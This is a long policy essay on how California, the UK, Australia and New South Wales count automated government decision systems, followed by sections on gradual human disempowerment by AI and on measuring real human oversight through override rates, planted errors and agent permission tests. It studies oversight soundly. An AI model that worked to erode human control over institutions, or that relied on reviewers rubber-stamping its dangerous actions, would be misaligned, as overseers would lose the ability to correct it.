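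The health care access department withdrew a funding portal from the count, explaining that it does not use AI, statistical modelling or data analytics "in determining eligibility". This suggests that the portal may determine eligibility another way, perhaps with fixed rules. If so, California has left out the portal because of the technique it uses, even though it affects who gets money. New York can leave out a benefits form in much the same way.

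The rehabilitation department reported a system called Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling, then withdrew it, saying that it only compiles data. The name suggests that the law covers the system, since the legal definition includes both data analytics and statistical modelling. The name may overstate what the system does, but the department published too little for readers to tell. A total alone would not have shown readers that the department had reported the system and then withdrawn it.

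### The question about immediate decisions

The technology department based its interviews on four questions:

- Does the agency have the relevant features switched on, and does it use them?
- Does the system materially affect people in a legal or similarly significant way?
- Which areas of life does it affect?
- Is the output simplified and used for "immediate decision making", or is it more complex and part of a fuller review before anyone acts?

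The question about immediate decisions combines two distinctions: whether the output is simplified, and whether officials act on it immediately. The law makes only the first distinction. A score still assists an official who considers it during a long review.

Suppose a benefits officer reads a claimant's file, interviews the claimant and looks at the risk score before deciding. The system is high-risk under the law because the score is a simplified output that assists a discretionary decision about benefits. But the office could truthfully say that the score is part of a fuller review. If it left the system out of the count for that reason, it would be applying a test closer to the federal threshold.

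The technology department does not seem to have applied the question this strictly in 2026. The employment department described Fraud Detect's output as one of many factors and said humans review all of it, but the system stayed on the list. None of the agencies that withdrew systems relied solely on the argument about fuller review.

Some evidence suggests the threshold could still rise. The transportation department wrote that one of its research systems does not "replace or substantially assist" human decisions, although the word "substantially" is not in the law. The three examples in the California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* also go further than the definition requires. In each, officials "rely upon" the system's output: a recommendation on benefits, a ranking of job applicants or the identification of a suspect. None of the examples covers an agency whose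 staff only consult a score.

### Two prison tools

The corrections department uses COMPAS and the CSRA together and describes the CSRA as a "second opinion". The two tools leave officials with very different amounts of choice.

| | COMPAS | CSRA |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Needs linked to crime, such as treatment for substance abuse | Risk of a felony arrest within three years of release |
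| Main information | A 74-question interview | Age, gender and criminal record |
| Main effect | Recommends a rehabilitation plan | Sets priority for education and training; a score of 5 bars entry to re-entry programmes |
| Can prison staff change the result? | Yes | Not if the score is automated |
| Entries in the inventory | 1 | 1 |

Staff learn never to treat a COMPAS score as the only factor. A counsellor who thinks a very old crime has pushed a prisoner's score too high can adjust the risk level and override the services the software suggests.

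The CSRA places people on a scale from 1 to 5. A moderate or high score can help a prisoner get into some rehabilitation courses, because the department gives priority to people at greater risk. But a score of 5 excludes a prisoner from the Male and Female Community Reentry Programs and leads to "High Control" supervision on parole. The California Code of Regulations makes the exclusion from the men's programme mandatory.

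A counsellor who disagrees with an automated score of 5 cannot change it, and neither can the department. The prisoner must appeal to the county that reported their criminal history. The county may be able to correct a record that includes someone else's conviction, but if the record is accurate, it is hard to see what an appeal could achieve. For example, the county probably cannot help a prisoner who thinks the formula gives too much weight to an old offence, because it did not write the formula.

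Missing data can have the same effect as a bad record. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Determination of Highest Control or Risk Classification*, a person who has no score when paroled receives a 5 for release purposes, which reflects the missing score rather than a prediction about that person.

Assembly Bill 302 covers "discretionary" decisions, but the regulation bars everyone with a 5, so staff have no discretion for the score to assist. A lawyer could argue that the law therefore doesn't cover this use of the CSRA, even though that use constrains officials far more than COMPAS does. The better reading is probably that the score and the regulation together replace discretion that staff would otherwise have, and the corrections department did list the tool. But another agency could use the same argument to leave out a system because its staff have no choice.

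The CSRA also contributes to the parole tracking system's recommendations, so one score can affect a person before release, on parole and when an officer considers ending parole. Parole agents can override those recommendations if they give reasons. The department monitors overrides of its recommended responses to violations, so it could probably calculate an override rate for those responses, but the inventory does not include one.

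The inventory also doesn't give error rates for either scoring tool. In 2019 the state auditor recommended that the corrections department validate both by January 2020 and revalidate them at least every five years. California State Auditor's *Report 2018-113 Recommendations* (2019) lists this as pending. The department says in the inventory that the University of California, Irvine, has revalidated the CSRA's automated scoring, and that independent researchers periodically validate COMPAS.

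### Who makes the final classification

The California Department of Technology offers guidance, but each agency decides what to report and whether to withdraw it. The department says an agency that is unsure what the law means should ask its own lawyers. It defends this arrangement as part of the state's "federated governance model", in which agencies are responsible for their own submissions. Agencies know best how their staff use a tool, and Porat's office may see a contract without knowing whether anyone uses the product.

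Copeland and Glaberson object that nobody verifies the answers and that agencies face no penalty for wrong ones. They name two systems missing from the 2026 list. One is an assessment system that they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled people. The other covers people on Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes, and predicts their risks and whether they use too few services.

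Melhado reports in *In California, labor and lawmakers at odds over guardrails* that state senator Christopher Cabaldon had mentioned two other systems at a hearing in April 2026. One automatically admits qualified school leavers to Cal State and the other determines eligibility for Medi-Cal, but neither is on the list.

Some of these omissions may be lawful. Automatic admission and Medi-Cal eligibility may depend on fixed criteria, which would put them outside the definition. The omission of the Medi-Cal risk model is harder to explain, because predicting people's risk and sorting them into tiers sounds very much like a simplified output. The agency could still argue that it uses the tiers to offer extra help, not to decide who gets care.

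CalMatters also noted the absence of Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, and of Cal State's version of ChatGPT. Neither is high-risk if people use it only to draft documents. But a general-purpose assistant can become high-risk when someone gives it a different task. Cal State's discontinued project, for example, was a customised chatbot that helped screen job applicants. An agency that classifies such a product only once, when it buys it, could miss a later change in use.

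The technology department could catch more omissions without taking over classification by asking its four questions of agencies that have bought a scoring tool but report nothing. It could start with the systems that critics and legislators have already named.

Copeland and Glaberson object more fundamentally that an inventory accepts these systems as a normal part of government and builds a costly bureaucracy around them. Legislators, however, had intended the inventory as a first step. According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1248 (Cabaldon)* (2026), the goal was to provide transparency before regulating further.

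Cabaldon's bill, SB 1248, would generally have stopped agencies from refusing a benefit or licence solely on the basis of automated output, and required a human to review such output first. Labour unions opposed it, partly because it set no clear standard for that review and required no review of favourable decisions. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back on 14 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026).

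The second inventory came out the following month. When senators considered the bill, the only official count they had was still zero.

The duty to report expires on 1 January 2029. Cabaldon proposed a bill to extend it to 2032, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 719 (Cabaldon)* (2026). But legislators replaced the bill's contents, and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 719* (2026) is about tracking the location of cars.

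## The United Kingdom and Australia: official disclosures checked from outside

Journalists challenged California's first inventory by naming systems that should have been on it. In Britain and Australia, outsiders have compiled their own lists or searched agency by agency, so readers can compare their findings with what governments disclose. Under strict conditions, researchers can also use two overlapping lists to estimate how many systems are missing from both.

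### What needs a British record

British departments fill in a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). A tool needs a record if it significantly influences a decision-making process with public effect, or if it interacts directly with the public. The government counts a tool's influence as significant if the tool meaningfully assists, supplements or fully automates the process. A process has public effect if, for example, it changes someone's finances, legal rights or eligibility for a programme.

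A tool that deals directly with the public needs a record even if it makes no decisions. A chatbot that answers questions on a government website therefore needs one, but a similar chatbot that helps staff with computer problems does not.

The same program can be in or out of scope depending on its use. In one official example, a department that uses handwriting-recognition software to digitise an archive needs no record, but one that uses it on paper application forms probably does, because applicants whose handwriting the software misreads may do worse. Models that only inform broad policy, such as a forecast of total demand for a service, are normally out of scope.

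If the hypothetical benefits office belonged to central government, its risk score would clearly need a record. It is less clear whether its rule engine would need one. The engine fully automates 7,000 decisions, but the UK government defines a tool as something that uses "complex algorithms" without saying how complex they must be. The government's earlier guidance, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), says that how a tool is used typically matters more than its complexity, which favours including the engine.

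To decide what to withhold, officials imagine that someone has requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act. They publish whatever they would release and remove or blur the rest. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing. The UK government expects such cases to be rare and warns departments not to use commercial secrecy too broadly.

### From six records to 125

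The government published the standard in November 2021 and tested it with volunteers the following year. The pilots produced six records, from central government, police forces and regulators, according to the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory. In February 2024 ministers announced that departments would have to use the standard.

In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a system since the standard became compulsory. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, admitted to the newspaper that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent". The law firm Burges Salmon quotes the remark in its article *How is AI being used in UK government*.

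By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them less than a year old, according to Data in Government. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, put the total at 125 in April 2026. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counted 136 records from 73 public bodies in a later collection from the official website. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of the benefits system, had six records, and no body had more. The much smaller Money and Pensions Service had five.

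The total includes records that nobody had to publish. Of the 36 records added in the months before May 2025, ten came from councils and devolved administrations, which the requirement does not cover. Another of the 36 describes the supercomputer the Met Office uses to forecast the weather, which seems to have little to do with decisions about individuals.

Most teams take three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, according to the 2023 guidance. Finding the tools takes longer. Each department has a named official who is supposed to map its tools, but that person depends on what colleagues and suppliers disclose. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who worked on the rollout, says in the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* that agreeing something in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their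 ATRS records".

The government also puts weak financial pressure on departments to comply. Departments seeking approval for some kinds of high-risk spending must explain how they are complying with the standard, but the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) says that answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection.

### All the tools that departments had identified

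The Government Digital Service, which runs the standard, reports that by December 2025 departments had published records for "all currently identified in-scope algorithmic tools (as of March 2025)". It says this gives "a full picture of how data and algorithms are used" in central government services.

The achievement does not cover any tool that a department started using, or discovered, after March 2025. It also does not cover arm's-length bodies, the agencies that run many public services at some distance from a ministry. The UK government names two of these bodies, the prison and probation service and the land registry, as examples of organisations within the mandatory scope. The campaign to help such bodies map their tools began only in July 2025. In a February 2026 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray was still describing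 a phased rollout.

Because the promise covers only tools a department has "identified", it is easier to keep if the department searches less carefully. A department that uses 20 in-scope tools, finds 12 and publishes 12 records has kept its promise, but its records cover only 60% of its tools. If another department with 20 tools searched harder, found 18 and published 15 records, it would have broken the promise despite covering 75%. The Government Digital Service could help readers tell these cases apart by publishing how many tools each department identified, how many records it withheld and how it searched.

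### The Public Law Project's register

In February 2023 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, opened its own register of government tools, Tracking Automated Government, which listed 41. By that October it listed 55 (Public Law Project, 2023). At the launch, the charity's legal director said the official records explained only six tools then in use.

The charity's announcement describes what an entry contains but not how the researchers found the tools. Users can search by public authority, read what is known about how a tool works, and see whether the authority assessed its effects on privacy and equality. The register also flags tools that may discriminate. It is meant for lawyers, journalists and people who may want to challenge a decision, so it probably contains a higher share of controversial tools than a random sample would.

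The official standard was still voluntary, and the charity included police forces and councils, which still have no duty to publish, so the gap between 41 and six does not show that departments had hidden 35 tools. But the comparison did show that an organisation without access to government files could describe many more tools than the government had. The gap may not have closed entirely. *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, an article from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, says that many high-risk British systems identified by campaigners remain unlisted.

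### A Home Office tool with no AI and a ranked list

Home Office enforcement staff use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to choose what to work on next. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* calls it a "secretive AI tool" and says its recommendations inform decisions about detention and removal. The campaign group spent a year making freedom-of-information requests before it received any details.

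The Home Office describes IPIC very differently in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on another person's request for information about the tool. It says IPIC applies "business rules" that its own staff wrote. Each rule includes or excludes certain conditions to suggest an immigration action for an official to consider, and the tool returns the results in order of priority. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation, and must enter an accepted action in another system before it can happen. The Home Office denies that IPIC automates decisions, learns from data or profiles people, and says it does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

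The ICO accepted this account and allowed the Home Office to withhold the remaining details. But it was applying freedom-of-information law and did not rule on whether IPIC needs a record under the transparency standard.

The Home Office's case for secrecy suggests that IPIC might fall within the standard's scope. It argued that people who knew the rules could get their cases ranked as extremely low priority, "thereby effectively evading lawful enforcement action". If a low ranking can have that effect, the ranking has considerable influence on who faces enforcement, even if an official reviews every recommendation. The standard covers tools that do triage within a wider process, and its scope test does not require a tool to learn from data. The Home Office could still reply that simple rules are not "complex algorithms", or that IPIC organises work without influencing decisions.

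Sensitive details alone wouldn't justify having no record. The Home Office has confirmed that IPIC exists and has released redacted documents about it, and in that situation the exemptions policy calls for a record with the sensitive parts removed. A UK government announcement already lists a record for another Home Office system, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, which, judging by its name, also sorts cases.

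### Australian agencies with permission to automate

Australian federal agencies generally need statutory authority before a computer can make a decision for them, so reviewers can use legislation to identify which agencies may be automating decisions, even when the agencies do not disclose it. Since 2001, for example, social security law has let the head of the department use computer programs to make any decision an official could make under that law.

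The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) used this approach in October 2025. It found 64 statutes that authorise automated decisions and 23 agencies that could rely on them, then searched the agencies' websites as a member of the public might. The OAIC published *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* on 21 January 2026, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore.

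| What the OAIC found | Agencies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agency disclosed that it automates decisions | 4 | 17% |
| Agency did not disclose it, but other evidence suggested it does | 2 | 9% |
| No evidence either way | 17 | 74% |

According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, the four were the tax office, the veterans' and health departments, and Services Australia, which pays benefits. None of the 23 had published a policy on when it automates decisions.

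The 17% is a share of all 23 agencies permitted to automate decisions, and as the OAIC points out, permission does not prove that an agency does so. The OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they automate, so the share of automating agencies that disclose it could be anywhere from 17%, if all 23 automate, to two thirds, if only the six in the first two rows do.

One of its case studies shows how an agency's true statement can still mislead readers. A regulator said that it did not use AI without human oversight, but legal documents showed that its online portal calculated fees automatically. Both could be accurate, since a fee calculator need not be AI. The OAIC therefore recommends that agencies disclose every kind of automation, including simple calculators, and list the decisions involved. It argues that freedom-of-information law already requires agencies to publish how they make decisions,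 and plans to say so expressly in its guidelines.

### Statements about AI that are hard to find

A separate Australian policy covers only AI. Since February 2025, federal agencies within its scope have had to publish a statement about how they use AI. Information Age reported that 55 met the deadline. The statements had to give only an overview, and many were vague. The tax office was running or developing 43 AI models, but described their role in broad terms such as "fraud detection". The agency that runs the national disability insurance scheme did not have to publish a statement, although it was seeking technology to predict how much support people need.

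A year later, researchers at the ADM+S centre looked for the statements and found none for 30 bodies that they thought might be covered (*Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). The Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the policy, considered those 30 out of scope, so the missing statements are not proven breaches. But outsiders could not tell which bodies the policy covered without asking. The researchers recommended an explicit list of covered bodies and one central place for the statements. Australia has no penalty for an agency that does not publish a statement.

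Agencies can also change their statements without notice. A university project, described in ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker*, saves and compares successive versions, so readers can see if an agency removes a use of AI it once disclosed.

### New South Wales asks, then asks again

The most thorough Australian attempt at a count covered one state, New South Wales. The state's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, had good reason to want one because the state's revenue office had automated orders that take unpaid debts directly from people's bank accounts. The number of orders a year rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. The Ombudsman's legal advice was that the system had operated unlawfully for about three years, because no authorised person had done the reasoning the law required.

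The Ombudsman commissioned a group of university researchers to find out what else the state had automated. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) reports their survey of state bodies and every local council. The survey covered recent, current and planned systems, with or without AI, that make decisions affecting people or help officials make them. It excluded internal business processes and clinical decisions.

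| | State bodies | Local councils |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 206 | 128 |
| Replied | 77 (37%) | 35 (27%) |
| Reported at least one system | 46 | 14 |
| Systems reported | 136 | 77 |

After the researchers had finished, the Ombudsman sent each department the answers from its part of government and asked what was missing. All the departments replied, including some that had ignored the survey. The state total rose by 46%, from 136 to 198, mostly because the Ombudsman asked again. The councils did not get a second request, so the final figure of 275 includes the original 77 local systems. The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) says that 77 of the state systems were new to the researchers, but the state total grew by only 62. Agencies had dropped some planned systems in the meantime, which may explain the difference.

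Few departments had a single unit that knew about all their systems. Some officials told the Ombudsman informally that disclosure might bring unwanted scrutiny or calls to stop using a system. The Ombudsman concluded that voluntary reporting would never produce a comprehensive register.

Agencies decided what to include, and the NSW Ombudsman's *Compendium of ADM systems* (2024) warns that the list also contains some entries that would probably not qualify on closer analysis. It includes a program that recognises frog calls and another that forecasts coastal waves, alongside software that helps to classify prisoners and a system called LARRY that checks whether households qualify for energy rebates.

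Agencies also decided what counted as one system. For example, staff at the state's registry of births, deaths and marriages disagreed about whether to report their whole database or only the online birth registration it supports. Weatherall and colleagues call their work "a mapping, not a counting" for this reason.

The state government has declined to build a public register of every automated system. According to a summary of InnovationAus' *NSW Government to Explore Central AI Office* (2024), it argued that the systems are too common and that nobody agrees on how to define them. The survey gives some support to both points, but it also shows that the Ombudsman can uncover dozens of systems by sending a second letter.

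### Estimating what two lists both miss

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, also works in principle with two lists of algorithms. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch another batch and see what share is marked. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish.

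The formula is:

N = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap

Suppose an official register lists 120 tools, a charity's register lists 60, and 12 appear on both. The official register contains 12 of the charity's 60 tools, or 20%. If the charity's tools are a fair sample of all tools, the official register is about 20% complete:

N = (120 × 60) ÷ 12 = 600

Together the two registers contain 168 different tools (120 + 60 − 12), so an estimated 432 are on neither. A single list cannot provide this estimate, even if its authors check every entry carefully.

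The estimate is reliable only if both lists cover the same kind of tool over the same period, the entries are matched correctly, and being on one list makes a tool neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Registers of algorithms are likely to meet none of these conditions.

### Well-known tools make the total look too small

Some tools are easier for everyone to find. A department is likely to register a system that has been in the newspapers, and a charity is likely to have read the same newspapers. Here is an invented government that really does use 600 tools, 100 of them well known:

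| | Well-known tools | Obscure tools | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| On the official list | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| On the charity's list | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| On both | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Estimate from the formula | 100 | 500 | 240 |

The lists are as long as before, but they now share 30 tools, so the formula gives 240 instead of 600. It works within each group but fails when applied to both at once. An analyst who knew which tools were obscure could estimate each group separately and add the results. But the estimate for obscure tools depends on only two matches. With one more match it would fall from 500 to 333, and with one fewer it would rise to 1,000.

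### Different aims and definitions make it look too big

A charity that looks for tools missing from the official register will find few that are on it. If the overlap fell from 12 to four for that reason, the estimate would triple to 1,800, even though the government had adopted no new tools.

Definitions can have a similar effect. Suppose 20 of the charity's 60 tools belong to police forces and councils that the official register does not cover, so they could hardly ever match an entry in it. Without them, the calculation is 120 × 40 ÷ 12, and the estimate falls from 600 to 400.

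Poor matching also inflates the estimated total, since a tool that has a technical name on one list and a nickname on the other looks like two tools. If the true overlap were 15 and the analyst found only 12, the estimate would be 600 instead of 480.

### Trying it on real registers

It is unclear whether anyone has applied capture-recapture to a register of algorithms, though Weatherall and colleagues had most of what the method requires. Besides their survey, they searched government websites, annual reports and procurement records for signs of automation and found 530 possible uses that seemed highly relevant. They could match only 12% to 18% of the 213 surveyed systems to anything in the public material.

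With those figures, and with every match treated as one of the 530, the formula gives about 2,900 to 4,400 systems. This is not a sound estimate for New South Wales, because the public material included abandoned proposals and systems outside the survey's scope, and several of the 530 could describe parts of one system. The researchers judged that the two datasets were not comparable and did not make this calculation.

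Their reasoning about the low overlap is less convincing. They argue that if the survey had just missed systems, all its entries should also have appeared in the public material. That holds only if the public material was nearly complete. Two accurate but very incomplete lists would also share few entries, so the low overlap could mean that both methods missed a great deal. It could equally mean that the methods were meant to find different things, and the overlap alone can't show which.

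The British lists of 2023 were too short for the method to be useful. With 55 tools on the Public Law Project's register and six official records, an overlap of one would give an estimate of 330 tools, an overlap of three would give 110, and an overlap of six would give 55. The later official list is long enough to try the method on, but an analyst would first have to remove police and council tools from both lists, along with any tools no longer in use.

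Canada's figures are slightly more promising. About 12 of the 18 compulsory assessments published by spring 2024 concerned tools on Joanna Redden's independent register of 303. If the assessed tools were a fair sample, her register was about two thirds complete, and the total was about 455. But the 12 is rounded, and 11 or 13 matches would give totals of about 496 or 420. The assessed tools were also easier to find, because the government had published documents about them, so her register was probably less complete than this estimate suggests.

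An auditor could produce a better second list than a campaign group. The auditor could visit offices picked at random, list every tool that meets the official definition and check how many are in the register. Random selection would keep the second list from favouring famous or hidden tools, and using the official definition would make the two lists comparable. Sampling procurement contracts would be cheaper, but it would miss tools like IPIC, whose rules the Home Office wrote itself.

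## Whether these counts can show a gradual loss of human control

Even a complete register of systems would not show whether people are losing control of the decisions those systems help to make. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over governments, economies and culture in small steps, as institutions come to need them less. This could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. Companies and governments would hand over one task after another because software did it better or more cheaply, and those that held back would fall behind.

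### Why a state might need its citizens less

On this account, citizens influence a state deliberately, by voting, protesting and complaining. They also influence it because it depends on them for taxes, soldiers, officials and everyday compliance with the law, which gives it reasons to look after them even between elections. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because no state has ever been without it.

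AI could weaken the state's dependence on its citizens in several ways. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth, the state could tax the profits and would lose less when its citizens were poor or badly educated. Governments that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less answerable to their people. Police and soldiers sometimes refuse orders, which automated surveillance and weapons might never do. And if AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, it could become too complicated for people to follow without AI help.

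Governments would have reasons to go along with this. Rival states would be automating too, and software can cost less than officials and does not take bribes or build its own power base. Public services might well improve. People would still vote and politicians would still pass laws, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people could no longer protect even their basic freedoms.

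Counts of automated decisions bear only on the part of this argument about officials. They might show that officials decide less than they used to, but not whether the treasury still depends on people's wages. Kulveit and colleagues would track that dependence through economic figures, such as the share of national income that goes to AI.

### Resistance, baselines and whether it would be bad

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument leaves out resistance. The feedback loops it describes all make matters worse, and none leads people to push back. Yet people have often organised against technologies, fought over them and changed their course. Jedlička therefore expects conflict, reversals and sudden turns, some set off by the mere expectation of advanced AI.

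Some of the cases in earlier sections support this. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare-benefits scandal, and Poland abandoned its profiling of unemployed people. But in both cases people could object to a specific injury or legal fault. Kulveit and colleagues describe a change that is harder to oppose, in which services improve while people's influence shrinks. People can resist that change only if they notice it, which is a good reason to want an indicator.

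The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the gradual disempowerment argument's assumption that institutions serve people well enough today for their corrective mechanisms to work. If that assumption is wrong, much of the argument needs re-examining. Anyone measuring a loss of control also needs to know how much control people had to begin with. If officials had ignored applicants for years, their office could hand its work to software without the applicants losing much influence.

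Other critics accept that people may lose relative power but doubt that this would be bad. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, yet many stayed comfortable and most other people gained. People with property and legal rights might likewise live well by trading with AI systems. But this would depend on courts and legislatures protecting that property and those rights, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, these institutions would have less and less reason to do so.

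### What an indicator would need

Low influence at one moment is not the same as permanent loss. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or disempower civilisation, disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Their formal authority could survive throughout. An indicator for public decisions would therefore need at least five things:

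- a unit of count and an influence threshold that stay the same for years, so that a change in the rules does not look like a change in practice;
- a known denominator, because 1,000 automated refusals mean one thing among 2,000 decisions and another among two million;
- a weight for what is at stake in each decision;
- a measure of how much people really influence the outcome, beyond whether somebody took part;
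- a measure of whether the office could take the work back.

The weights can greatly change the result. Suppose a government automates a million parking fines and leaves 1,000 asylum decisions to officials. The automated share is 99.9% if every decision counts equally, but 50% if one asylum decision counts as much as 1,000 fines. Nobody can derive the right weight from data, so it would be safer to publish separate figures for each kind of decision.

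Real influence is the hardest to define. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for it. The system's behaviour must respond to the human's reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A system that runs by itself and lets people intervene only in an emergency fails the first condition, even with a prominent stop button.

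The government counts do poorly against the list.

| Count | How it measures up |
|---|---|
| Sweden | The auditors had a denominator and found that software decided 82% of cases alone, but they counted only once and left out decisions that officials made with software's advice. |
| EU moderation database | Platforms file a record of each decision all year round, but they label automation inconsistently, and the decisions are private ones. |
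| EU AI Act database | It seems that nobody has to register a high-risk system before December 2027, and the entries will not show how many people a system has assessed. |
| New York City | Agencies have reported under one law for four years, but a model that ranks child-welfare investigations adds no more to the total than captioning software. |
| Netherlands | The register grew twice as fast before a deadline as after it, so its growth mostly reflects how quickly public bodies register. |
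| Canada | The impact levels give a rough weight for stakes, but departments have published only about 26 assessments. |
| United States | Agencies report every year, but the White House budget office has changed both what they list and the threshold for flagging a use as risky. |
| California | The total rose from zero to six, although agencies had been running some of the six for years. |
| United Kingdom | The rise from six records to 125 followed a new duty to publish, so it is weak evidence of growing use. |
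| New South Wales | The state total rose by 46% mostly because the Ombudsman asked departments a second time. |

None of these totals comes with an override rate or a test of whether officials could manage without the system. Sweden comes closest to having a usable series. If its auditors repeated the count every year with the same definitions, it would show how much of the work officials no longer handle, but not what happens in the cases they still do.

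### When overrides fall from 1,600 to 80

A hypothetical licensing office makes 10,000 decisions a year. Software makes 2,000 of them alone. In the other 8,000, it recommends an outcome and an officer decides.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated decisions | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Decisions with a recommendation | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Overrides | 1,600 | 80 |
| Automated share | 20% | 20% |
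| Override rate | 20% | 1% |
| Decisions that match the software's answer | 8,400 (84%) | 9,920 (99.2%) |

A register would list the same system in both years, and a Swedish-style count would give the same automated share. Yet by the fifth year, the outcome differs from the software's answer in only 80 of 10,000 cases.

This may be good news or bad. Assume for simplicity that each case has a right answer and that officers never overrule a correct recommendation. The override rate is then the share of recommendations that are wrong multiplied by the share of those errors that officers catch:

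override rate = error rate × catch rate

In the fifth year the left side is 1%, and very different pairs of numbers on the right produce it.

| Year 5 | Better recommendations | More deference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 80 (1%) | 1,600 (20%) |
| Errors that officers catch | 80 (100%) | 80 (5%) |
| Wrong decisions that the office issues | 0 | 1,520 |

If the recommendations have improved, the officers are doing their job and have less to correct. If the officers have become more deferential, the office now issues 1,520 wrong decisions a year that its staff would once have caught. Both explanations could also be partly right. Real officers sometimes overrule good recommendations too, which adds another unknown.

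### Planted errors and blind decisions

The office could measure the catch rate by planting errors. Over the year, it adds 200 test files with recommendations it knows are wrong, and removes the files before any decision goes out. If officers catch 190, the catch rate is 95%. Dividing the 1% override rate by 95% gives an error rate of about 1.05%, or 84 wrong recommendations, about four of which get past the officers. If they catch 10, the catch rate is 5% and the implied error rate is 20%.

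The estimate is rough because it rests on only 10 catches. The true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%, which would put the error rate between about 11% and 42%. That range is still enough to rule out the good explanation. The planted errors also have to resemble the software's real ones. An application from someone born in 1850 would test whether officers are paying attention at all, but not whether they would notice a subtle misreading of the rules.

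Blind decisions can show how much the software's recommendations change outcomes. The office picks 400 of the 8,000 files at random and gives each to a second officer, who decides without seeing the recommendation. If these officers disagree with the software in four files (1%), its recommendations now almost always match what people would have decided without it. If they disagree in 80 files (20%), while officers who see the recommendation overrule it in only 1% of cases, seeing it appears to change about 19% of outcomes, or 1,520 decisions a year.

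The office should give some files to two officers working blind, because people also disagree with one another. If the two differ on 10% of files, the software accounts for less of the 20% than it seems to. After five years with the software, officers may also have learned to decide as it does, even when they work blind. To detect this, the office could keep some files that officers decided unaided in the first year and have its current staff decide them again.

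In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) say they want AI companies to report how often staff reject deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code. They cite two existing tests as precedents. American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to see how often they notice, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents only the examiners know. The paper also warns that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

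The AI company Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code, which can ask the user for permission before it acts. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports on a test with 1,053 paid developers, in which one permission request partway through each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker would have blocked 89% of these commands.

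Paid testers had less at stake than people working on their own systems, and Anthropic was arguing for the checker, but these facts are unlikely to explain all of a 75-percentage-point gap. The gap also shows that human control and safety can move in opposite directions. A company that replaced its human approvers with the checker would probably prevent more damage, even though an indicator of human control would record a loss.

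### Review time, appeals and switching the system off

Planting errors takes effort, so an office might prefer figures it already has. The time officers spend on each case is the easiest to collect. The licensing office's 8,000 reviews take 1,600 hours a year at 12 minutes a file, roughly one full-time job, but only 100 hours at 45 seconds a file. An officer cannot read a 30-page file in 45 seconds, so very short times are good evidence that the human contributes little.

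Longer review times are much weaker evidence of whether an officer properly reviewed a case. An officer may leave a file open during lunch, or spend ten minutes looking for reasons to agree with the software. Better software can also shorten a proper review by putting the relevant page first. A very short review time is therefore a useful warning, but review time is a poor target.

Reversals on appeal are useful because someone outside the office has looked at the case. Suppose the office refuses 2,000 applications, 100 people appeal and 30 win. The reversal rate is 30% of appeals but 1.5% of refusals, and the true error rate could be above or below either figure. People who do not understand a refusal, or cannot afford help, may not appeal. If the number of successful appeals falls, the decisions may have improved or people may have stopped appealing.

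Of these measures, only the staff's ability to do the work without the system concerns reversibility. Suppose an officer works 1,600 hours a year and takes an hour to decide an application unaided. Deciding all 10,000 applications would then take just over six full-time officers. If the office has kept only one, that officer could decide 1,600 a year, or 16% of them. The office could check this estimate by having staff decide a random sample of files with the system switched off, and measuring how long they take and how many they get wrong.

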